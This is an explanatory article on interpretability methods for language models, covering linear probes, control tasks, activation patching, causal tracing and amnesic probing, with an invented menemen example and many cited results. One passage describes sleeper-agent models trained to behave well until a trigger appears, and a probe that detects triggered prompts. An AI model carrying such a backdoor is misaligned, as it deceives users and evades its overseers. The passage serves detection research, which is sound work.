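# Causal tracing and inference-time intervention as complements to probing language models

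## How a language model computes an answer, and three questions about its insides

Causal tracing and inference-time intervention are ways of studying what happens inside a language model as it turns input text into output text. Researchers use them alongside probing, an older method that requires less computation, in which they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is *decodable*, meaning that it can be read from that activity. This doesn't establish whether the model's output depends on the information, or through what steps. Interventions can test for dependence because they change the internal activity in the middle of a run. Researchers use tracing methods to look for how the activity contributes to the output.

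An invented example helps to keep these apart. A user types "I'm Turkish. What should I cook for breakfast?" and a chat model replies "Menemen", a dish of eggs, tomatoes and peppers. The user's nationality may have shaped the reply, or the model might suggest menemen to anyone who asks about breakfast. We can't tell which from the reply alone.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters from a fixed vocabulary. It starts by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that training has assigned to that token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer adds two things to the vector at every token position. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations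 in GPT*,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of that layer's attention part, and $m$ is the contribution of its MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron).

Since layers only ever add, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a trace of the word "Turkish" can be in the stream at layer 30 because an early layer put it there, even if no layer in between has used it. This is one reason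 why finding information in the stream is weak evidence that the model uses it.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head (one of several that work in parallel within a layer) computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of what it reads there. Elhage and colleagues show that which positions a head reads from can be separated from what it copies, and circuit tracing later uses this separation. Because heads cannot read from later positions, the nationality in the example cannot be present at the token "I'm", which comes before "Turkish". It can be present at the end of the question only if attention has carried it there.

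An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the stream. The entries of the longer list are called *neurons*. If attention brings "Turkish" and "breakfast" together at one position, an MLP could plausibly turn the pair into something closer to "menemen". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, gives the same rough division of labour, in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

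After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vocabulary held only three tokens, "menemen", "eggs" and "porridge", with logits 5, 4 and 2. Their probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 4%. The model then picks a token, either the likeliest one or a random draw according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and computes the next. A reply of two hundred tokens therefore involves two hundred such predictions, and most current methods for finding internal mechanisms explain just one of them.

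### Concepts as directions

A *representation* is a pattern in the model's internal activity that carries information about something, such as a word, a fact or a plan. What would a representation of "this user is Turkish" look like in a list of several thousand numbers? Usually no single number does the job. The common working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a *direction*: a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers, so that a vector contains more or less of the concept as it moves along that line. The classic illustration comes from vectors for single words, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". On this picture the stream at the end of the cooking question is a sum,

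$$h \approx x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

with one direction $W$ for Turkish, another for breakfast, another for being a request, and so on, and with each $x$ giving the strength of its concept. To estimate a strength, one takes the dot product of $h$ with the relevant direction. A linear probe does much the same, with a direction that it has learned from labelled examples.

It is still unclear how far this claim holds. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all concepts are best described as directions, from a weak version, that only some are. They cite several counterexamples to the strong version and treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Most of the probing and steering experiments require only the weak version.

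Individual neurons in language models seem rarely to stand for a single concept, which is why researchers search for directions instead. A typical neuron is active for several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In one experiment, they trained a network to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were often present, the network gave the two most important concepts an axis each and dropped the other three, but when each concept was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

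Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72° apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on each of its two neighbours, and at about −0.81 on the two directions across from it. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81. The 0.31 remains as interference, which is tolerable as long as the concepts seldom occur together. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model with more dimensions can represent a great many rare concepts with only slight interference. Because of this overlap, an intervention that pushes along the Turkish direction also pushes a little along every direction that overlaps with it.

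Researchers have demonstrated superposition in toy networks, but it is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons mix concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so mixed neurons do not prove superposition.

*Sparse dictionary methods* try to find the shared, overlapping directions along which concepts may lie, by training a second network on the model's recorded activity. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the stream has dimensions. Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature*, and the autoencoder learns to rewrite each activity vector as a weighted sum of a few features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. A researcher chooses a probe's concept before training it, but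 labels an autoencoder's features after training, by inspecting the texts on which each one is active.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified the features that best distinguished statements about 22 countries and regions in several open models. These included features for olives and olive oil that Mediterranean countries shared, and a tea feature common to most countries. Such labels are rough. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) rely heavily on features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, but concede that the notion "remains fuzzy". Some researchers also build causal influence into the definition of a feature. It is safer here to use the narrower sense, in which a feature is a unit that a sparse dictionary method finds, that is active on few inputs, and that often matches a concept people recognise. Whether the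 model's output depends on the feature must then be tested.

### Changing one thing and running again

The test is an *intervention*. A transformer's computation is repeatable, so the same text gives the same logits apart from small numerical noise. A researcher can run the model once and record its internal activity, then rerun it on the same text with one piece of that activity changed, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Everything upstream of the change stays the same and the model recomputes everything downstream, so any difference in the output beyond the noise comes from the change.

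In the menemen example, suppose the researcher removes the Turkish direction from the stream halfway up the model, and the logit for "menemen" drops from 5 to 3 while the other logits stay the same. The probability of "menemen" falls from 71% to 24%. The probability of "eggs" rises from 26% to 67%, even though its logit hasn't changed, because probabilities must sum to one. The effect can therefore look larger or smaller depending on whether the researcher reports logits or probabilities, and for which word.

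Deleting "I'm Turkish" from the prompt would be a weaker experiment. It could show that the reply depends on those words, but it changes the activity at many positions and layers together, so it cannot single out a representation. Intervening directly on the model's internal activity can, but the experimenter has to replace whatever is removed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual replacements as zeros, an average over other inputs, the value from one other input, and the value from a noisy version of the same input. The choice determines what is being compared. Using an average compares the Turkish user with a typical user, and using the value from a French user's conversation compares Turkish with French, but zeros may not correspond to any user.

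### Three questions about one reply

*Is the information there?* For the invented user, the question is whether someone could recover "Turkish" from the stream. Many studies have recovered this kind of information from real models. For example, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used linear probes to read users' demographic attributes from the residual stream of a Llama 2 chat model. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the wording of the conversations, with no language model involved, predicts the same attributes almost as well. It is therefore debatable whether the stream holds a summary of the user or only the words that reveal these attributes.

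*Does the output depend on it?* A model can contain information that does not affect its answer. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, which is correct for most pumpkins there. The model has the knowledge, but asking in Japanese is not enough to make the answer reflect it.

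The experiment closest to the case of the invented user is in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026). The researchers had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles in the persona of a British or a Chinese academic. A probe identified the persona's nationality from the model's internal activity during writing with 96.8% accuracy. This is not very surprising, since the prompt stated the nationality, but little of that information seems to have appeared in the texts. They showed no significant difference in grammar or in habits such as hedging, and a classifier given only their words did no better than guessing. Jackson and colleagues point out that they did not intervene on the representation, so its role in the writing is unknown. The texts might also differ in ways that the grammatical tests did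 not cover.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) did intervene, using film recommendations instead of recipes. They computed the difference in internal activity between conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age and matched neutral ones, then removed that direction while the model generated its list. In some models and for some attributes, the hint lost much of its influence, which is evidence that the model used the representation. From here on, a representation is *used* if changing it, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. Use is relative to a particular output. A representation of the invented user's nationality might affect the choice of dish but not the oven temperature.

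*By what steps does it get there?* Suppose that removing "Turkish" does change the dish. The model might go from Turkish to Turkish cuisine, then combine that with breakfast to reach menemen. Or it might have learned a single association that leads from "Turkish" and "breakfast" straight to the dish. Removing the nationality has the same effect in both cases, but replacing Turkish cuisine with Japanese cuisine partway through the computation could distinguish them. If the model uses the cuisine step and has no strong shortcut beside it, the reply should become a Japanese breakfast even though the nationality stays Turkish. Unlike a memorised pairing, a general cuisine step would also carry over to lunch and dinner.

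The answer to one question only partly constrains the answers to the others. A model cannot use information that is absent, but it can use information that a simple probe misses, for instance because the information is not encoded along a direction in the model's activations. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the output is independent of that information.

### Two senses of "causal tracing"

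Researchers use the name "causal tracing" in both a narrow and a broad sense. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for an experiment with three runs. In the first, the model completes a sentence about, say, the Space Needle with "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original activity at one position and layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. This is one kind of *activation patching*, which means copying activity from a run on one input into a run on another and measuring the change in output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses "causal tracing" only for the noise version, while *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) and *Agentic Large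 Language Models* (2026) list it as another name for patching in general.

Since 2025, "tracing" has also referred to a different method. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a diagram for a single prompt that shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Meng's experiment maps the places where restored activity brings the answer back, while the diagram offers a hypothesis about the intermediate steps, which researchers then test with interventions. *ADAG* (2026) uses "circuit tracing" more broadly, for any search for the internal components behind a particular output.

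From here on, *causal tracing* means any method for finding how internal representations contribute to an output. *Noise-and-restore tracing* means the 2022 experiment, and *circuit tracing* means the 2025 method of Ameisen and colleagues.

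## What a probe shows about a representation

### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe is a logistic regression whose input is the model's internal activity at one layer and one token position. To look for the invented user's nationality, a researcher might collect 2,000 conversations, half of them with Turkish users, and run the model on each. From every run they keep the residual-stream vector $h$ after, say, layer 20 at the last token of the question. The probe turns that vector into a probability,

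$$P(\text{Turkish} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a single number. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself stays as it is. The probability crosses 50% exactly where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, so the probe amounts to a flat boundary through the space of possible vectors, and $w$ is the direction at right angles to that boundary.

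Only accuracy on held-out conversations counts, because if $h$ has 4,096 entries, the probe has more weights than training examples and can usually fit all 2,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Near-duplicates, such as two versions of one conversation, have to go on the same side of the split, or the test partly measures memorization. Researchers then often run a layer sweep, in which they repeat the procedure at every layer, or every fourth, and plot accuracy against depth. Reporting only the best layer overstates the probe's accuracy unless the researcher chose that layer using separate data.

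A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021) makes this point in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, using an example accuracy of 87.8%. The baseline can be always guessing the most common label, a probe on simple word vectors, or a probe on a copy of the model with random weights. The probe on the random copy often does surprisingly well, because even a random network passes on a good deal of information about its input.

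High held-out accuracy establishes that a flat boundary separates the two groups at this layer and position, for inputs like those in the test. Belinkov also describes probing as a way of estimating the mutual information between the property and the representation, which is how much one reveals about the other. But the model computes its internal activity from the text, so the activity cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. And if the activity preserves everything in the text, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out. A successful linear probe is therefore interesting more for the convenient form of the information than for its presence, and it does not show whether any later layer uses that form.

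### A perfect probe on an unused coordinate

A network with two internal numbers is enough to show this. Let the concept $z$ be either $+1$ or $-1$, and let the network copy it into both numbers and compute its output from the first:

$$h_1 = z, \qquad h_2 = z, \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1$$

A probe on $h_2$ alone predicts $z$ correctly every time, yet setting $h_2$ to zero leaves the output at $3z$. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes the output zero regardless of $z$, while the probe on $h_2$ still predicts $z$ perfectly.

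Giving the probe both numbers doesn't show which one the output depends on. They are identical, so a logistic regression with the usual penalty gives them equal weight. The factor of 3 belongs to a later part of the network that isn't used to train the probe, so changing the output to $3h_2$, or to a constant, would leave the probe exactly the same. Belinkov makes the same complaint about probes on real models, where the experiment no longer uses the model's own predictions once the researcher has extracted the representations.

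In real models, a probe can succeed without the output depending on the property for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

### The probe may have learned the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the representation. Hewitt and Liang measured this contribution using ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, not a transformer, and part-of-speech tagging, where each word gets one of 45 grammatical tags.

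For comparison, they invented a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might have tag 12 in every sentence. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

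| Probe and representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

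The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on real tags and by more than twenty points on random ones, though even the linear probe predicts 71% of the random tags correctly. The nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the memorisation while barely reducing that accuracy, but dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help.

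The table also casts doubt on layer sweeps, which compare probe accuracy across layers. The probe predicts tags slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2, but its selectivity is clearly higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from layer 1, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag.

That explanation also points to a weakness in the control. The control is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself, but success on the random tags also depends on the representation, which has to preserve word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, but the paper's other tests ranked the same probe as the one that learned least by itself.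 Voita and Titov (2020) propose another remedy, which is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites one of their results, in which accuracy was similar on a real task and its control (97.5% and 91.9%), but the control labels took more than five times as many bits to transmit (470 kilobits against 85).

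Belinkov adds that giving each word a random label works for properties of words, but that it is less clear what to randomise for whole sentences. Recent studies adapt the control to the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which uses small synthetic tasks, the gap is almost as large as possible. Probes for parity scored at least 99.97%, and probes on shuffled labels stayed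 within 0.2 points of 50%.

### The probe may be reading a different property

A selective probe can still detect something other than the property it is meant to measure. Many English words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar may mainly be detecting which word is present. Similarly, a probe for nationality may be detecting the names of dishes. *How High Is 0.6?* raises the same doubt about demographic probes.

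Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, deal with correlated properties by running the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts a property from the activity. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activity from a whole set of candidate properties, then repeats the regression with one property left out. The measure is the unexplained variance,

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2,$$

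which is the share of the variation in the activity that the regression fails to reproduce. If leaving out grammar makes the fit worse even though the word vectors are still there, then the activity reflects something about grammar that those vectors do not supply.

In tests on BERT, an early transformer for text, words contributed more than grammar, but grammar also contributed independently. The success of grammar probes on BERT therefore isn't merely a by-product of word identity.

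The method also puts different properties on a common scale. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures don't show that the speaker matters more to the representation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in number of classes. In the reverse regression, leaving out the speech sounds worsened the fit more than leaving out the speaker. After the researchers retrained the model to identify speakers, the top layers represented almost nothing but the speaker. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers at well above the baseline, though the sounds accounted for hardly any of the variation.

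These contributions depend on which properties go into the regression and how richly each is described, and Shen and colleagues state that their method is observational. In the two-number network, $z$ explains all the variation in both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so an encoding probe would give both the same score, although only one affects the output. A component that accounts for a large share of the variance can also have less effect than a small one, because a later layer can multiply the small component by a large weight.

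### The model may have no need for the information

A representation can also contain information for reasons other than the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which all the main verbs were in the past tense. Telling past from present could not help a network trained on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

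They then probed both networks for tense, using new sentences, half of them in the past tense. In one typical network the probe scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-only training. The two scores were also close for whether the subject was singular or plural (79.5% and 78.8%) and for whether the object was (76.1% and 75.5%). The test sentences used different verbs and nouns from the training sentences, so the probes can't have memorised the answers word by word.

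Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, probe accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to the low 60s, but it was still above chance and about the same whether or not the task required tense. In another experiment, the networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the answer, but they were less accurate in smaller networks.

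These were recurrent and bag-of-words networks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a modern transformer. The mechanism should still apply, because unused information can also remain in a transformer's residual stream.

Several 2026 studies report the same gap in current models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model picked the wrong one of about fifty candidate answers, a probe on the final layer still found the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) shows that the size of the gap depends on the model. Linear directions for a concept's category were readable in all four models tested, and in two Llama models they also gave a fair amount of control over the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B the directions were often just as readable but gave only weak control.

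A single probe's direction can combine features that strongly affect the model's answers with features that affect them much less. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma 2 9B and used a sparse autoencoder to break its direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features; fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

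The shared features were bound to do well, since the researchers selected them partly for their effect on the output. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Still, the probe's weights didn't show which of its features the answer depended on. The researchers had to remove features to find out. Amnesic probing applies the same idea by erasing what a probe can read and observing how the output changes. Because a probe's weights don't show what the output depends on, its direction can also be a poor choice for steering.

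### What probes are good for

Probing takes little compute. The model runs once on each text, and the probe is then fitted by regression on the saved vectors, which takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer. This makes it practical to check every layer for dozens of properties before putting effort into interventions. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

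A probe's failure can also be evidence against a hypothesis. If someone proposes that by layer 20 the user's nationality lies along a direction at the last token of the question, but linear probes with plenty of training data do no better than chance there, the proposal is probably wrong. Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, while Barez and colleagues count "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the misuses of probing. I don't think they really disagree, provided the conclusion covers only the kind of encoding the probe can detect. A failed linear probe is evidence against a linear code at that layer and position, but the model could still encode nationality nonlinearly there, or linearly two tokens earlier.

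For monitoring, a probe may only need to predict a model's behaviour, whether or not the direction it finds drives that behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The detector was a single direction, computed by taking the model's average activity when its answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes and subtracting the average when it was no. None of the examples used to compute it contained the trigger or the bad behaviour. Scoring new prompts along this direction separated triggered from untriggered ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

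A probe used as an alarm still needs the correlation to hold on new inputs. MacDiarmid and colleagues probably had an easy case, since they attribute their result to how far apart the two kinds of activity lay, which meant many directions would have separated them. If a probe raises no alarm, that is also only weak evidence that the model is safe, and Barez and colleagues advise against judging a model safe from probes.

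### "Causal Tongue-Tie": a readable answer that the model does not give

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a large gap between what a probe recovers and what models answer, and followed up with an intervention. They focused on 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect, from the CLadder benchmark, whose stated evidence contradicts common sense. In one, smoking prevents lung cancer. Nine open chat models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered between 35% and 52.5% of these questions correctly, no better than guessing. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt, trained only on items that agree with common sense, recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model.

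Probes at layers 8 and 16 all scored above 91%, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of layer. Control tasks gave a selectivity of 0.30 to 0.36. The answer format strongly affected Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy, which rose from 26.3% on the plain yes/no question to 98.8% when the model had to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one from effect to cause. The information can therefore reach the output, but not reliably as a "yes" or "no".

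It is less certain what the probe detects. Each question has a twin with cause and effect exchanged, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label partly coincides with the form of the question, so a probe could score well by detecting which way round the question is. Their control task can't rule this out because it gives both twins the same random label. They therefore wrote stricter items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In Qwen2.5 14B, the probe was right on all of these, but so were the model's yes/no answers. The stricter items therefore support the claim that causal direction is readable, but they don't reproduce the gap between the probe and the model's answers. The probe was also sensitive to wording. When trained on one phrasing, it averaged 67.2% on four others. On one group of items left out of its training, it fell to 8.3% while the model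 answered all of them correctly, which shows that probes can miss information the model evidently has.

To test for use, Ding and Zhang first removed a direction. For 30 pairs of twin questions in Qwen2.5 7B, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed between the twins, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then took the main direction $v$ along which the internal states of commonsense twins differ and projected it out at layer 27:

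$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The divergence fell by 96.3%. Removing a direction derived in the same way from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction left it about the same (+0.7%). Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction when it compares the twins.

This is weaker evidence than the 96.3% suggests. Layer 27 is the model's last, so only a final rescaling and the output matrix come after it. Removing the main difference between two states there will make the two outputs alike almost regardless of what that difference is, even if it is word order. The direction $v$ is also not the probe's own $w$. LEACE, a method that aims to erase everything a linear probe could read about the label, reduced the divergence by only 21.6%. One plausible reading is that most of what the projection removed was something other than the answer.

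Ding and Zhang next tried to change the model's answers by changing the component of the state along $v$, which averaged 26.25 on commonsense items and 24.09 on the others. Setting it to 26.25 on the 80 anti-commonsense items moved yes/no accuracy from 50.0% to 51.2%, and setting it two standard deviations higher gave 48.7%. Doing the same along the nonsense direction gave 51.2%, and along a random direction 50.0%. Giving commonsense items the lower average moved their accuracy from 53.7% to 51.2%, and lowering the value further had the same result. Ding and Zhang call this inconclusive because, with 80 items, they could not have resolved a change of less than about ten points. Also, the correct answer is "yes" for 47.5% of the anti-commonsense items and "no" for the rest, so there is no reason to expect that moving them all towards one value would correct them. Giving each question the value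 from its own twin would be a better test.

Finally, they replaced the whole state. Qwen2.5 7B had answered 42 of the items incorrectly. At the last token of each, they substituted the layer-27 state from a commonsense item that the model had answered correctly, and 24 of the 42 answers became correct. States from other items chosen at random corrected 13, adding the average difference between the two groups corrected 8, and reinserting an item's own state corrected none. But layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing the entire state there also replaces the answer, and the model gives the answer it would have given to the other question. The 24 corrections are therefore the cases where that answer was also right for the original question. To show that the model uses the causal information, they would have to replace the state at an earlier layer, where enough computation remains for the information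 to affect the answer.

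## Testing whether the output depends on a representation

An intervention can show what the model would have done without the information. To put this in numbers, let $y(x)$ be some measure of the output on an input $x$, such as the logit of "menemen" for the invented Turkish user. Let $y(x;\, r \leftarrow r')$ be the same measure when a researcher overwrites the representation $r$ with another value $r'$. The effect of the change is

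$$\Delta = y(x;\, r \leftarrow r') - y(x)$$

The model uses $r$, in the sense defined earlier, if $\Delta$ is not zero. But a large enough random change to the residual stream will disturb almost any output, so the researcher also has to show that equally large changes in other directions affect the output less.

A representation is *necessary* for a behaviour if replacing it stops the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if inserting it into a run without the behaviour produces the behaviour. Neither result guarantees the other. If overwriting "Turkish" with "French" stops the model from recommending menemen, the representation of nationality was necessary. If copying "Turkish" into a French user's conversation makes the model recommend menemen, it was sufficient, at least in a conversation that already mentioned breakfast and asked for a dish.

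### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probes to test whether a model needs particular information to make its predictions. If a model uses a word's part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less well once that information is removed. They ran the test on BERT, which is trained to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides.

They first train a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final vectors. Then they project the vectors so that this classifier can no longer tell the classes apart. For a two-way distinction, this is the projection Ding and Zhang used, applied to the classifier's direction. A second classifier, trained on the projected vectors, usually still does better than guessing, because other directions carry some of the same information. So they remove its directions too, and repeat until a new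 classifier scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). Finally, they pass the resulting vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words, and count how many words it still predicts correctly.

One control removes the same number of random directions, since removing any directions might reduce accuracy. The other gives the correct labels back to the model, retrains the output stage, and checks whether accuracy recovers. If it doesn't, the projection removed more than the property.

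| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
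| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT got 94% of the words right, because in this version of the experiment it could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy started at 57%. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered it to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell mainly on small grammatical words. On determiners such as "the" it fell from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

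Phrase boundaries most clearly show the difference between information a probe can read and information the model uses. A probe identifies them far better than chance, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers and no longer relied on it at the end.

They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal (p = 0.87). This finding, often taken as the main result, is more fragile than it sounds because it rests on only six properties and raw accuracy ignores how easy each property is to guess. For example, the probe's 93.5% accuracy for named entities is only seven points above the baseline. Subtracting the baselines changes the rank correlation across the six properties from about −0.09 to 0.77. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a property a probe can read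 can be irrelevant to the output.

Another problem with the top row of the table is that BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so removing 738 directions can leave little, whatever those directions stand for. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for the first three properties with a version of INLP that removed even more directions. For two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so by the original standard the results are no evidence that BERT uses those two. In both cases BERT got about 5% of the words right after random removal, compared with 8.7% after the removal of grammatical relations and 14.6% after the removal of the 45 tags.

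They then tried gentler methods. *Mean projection* removes one direction per class, pointing from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class, so for the 45 tags it removes 45 directions instead of 765. BERT still got 65.4% of the words right afterwards, compared with 93.9% after losing 45 random directions. When they removed the tags with LEACE, the erasure method that Ding and Zhang also tried, BERT got 71.0% right. So BERT seems to use part of speech, but mean projection lowered its accuracy by only 29 points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

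### Completeness and selectivity

A removal can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 tags at one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes at later layers still recovered most of it, losing 6 to 13 points. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find at one layer, so later layers may rebuild the property from a nonlinear code or from other positions.

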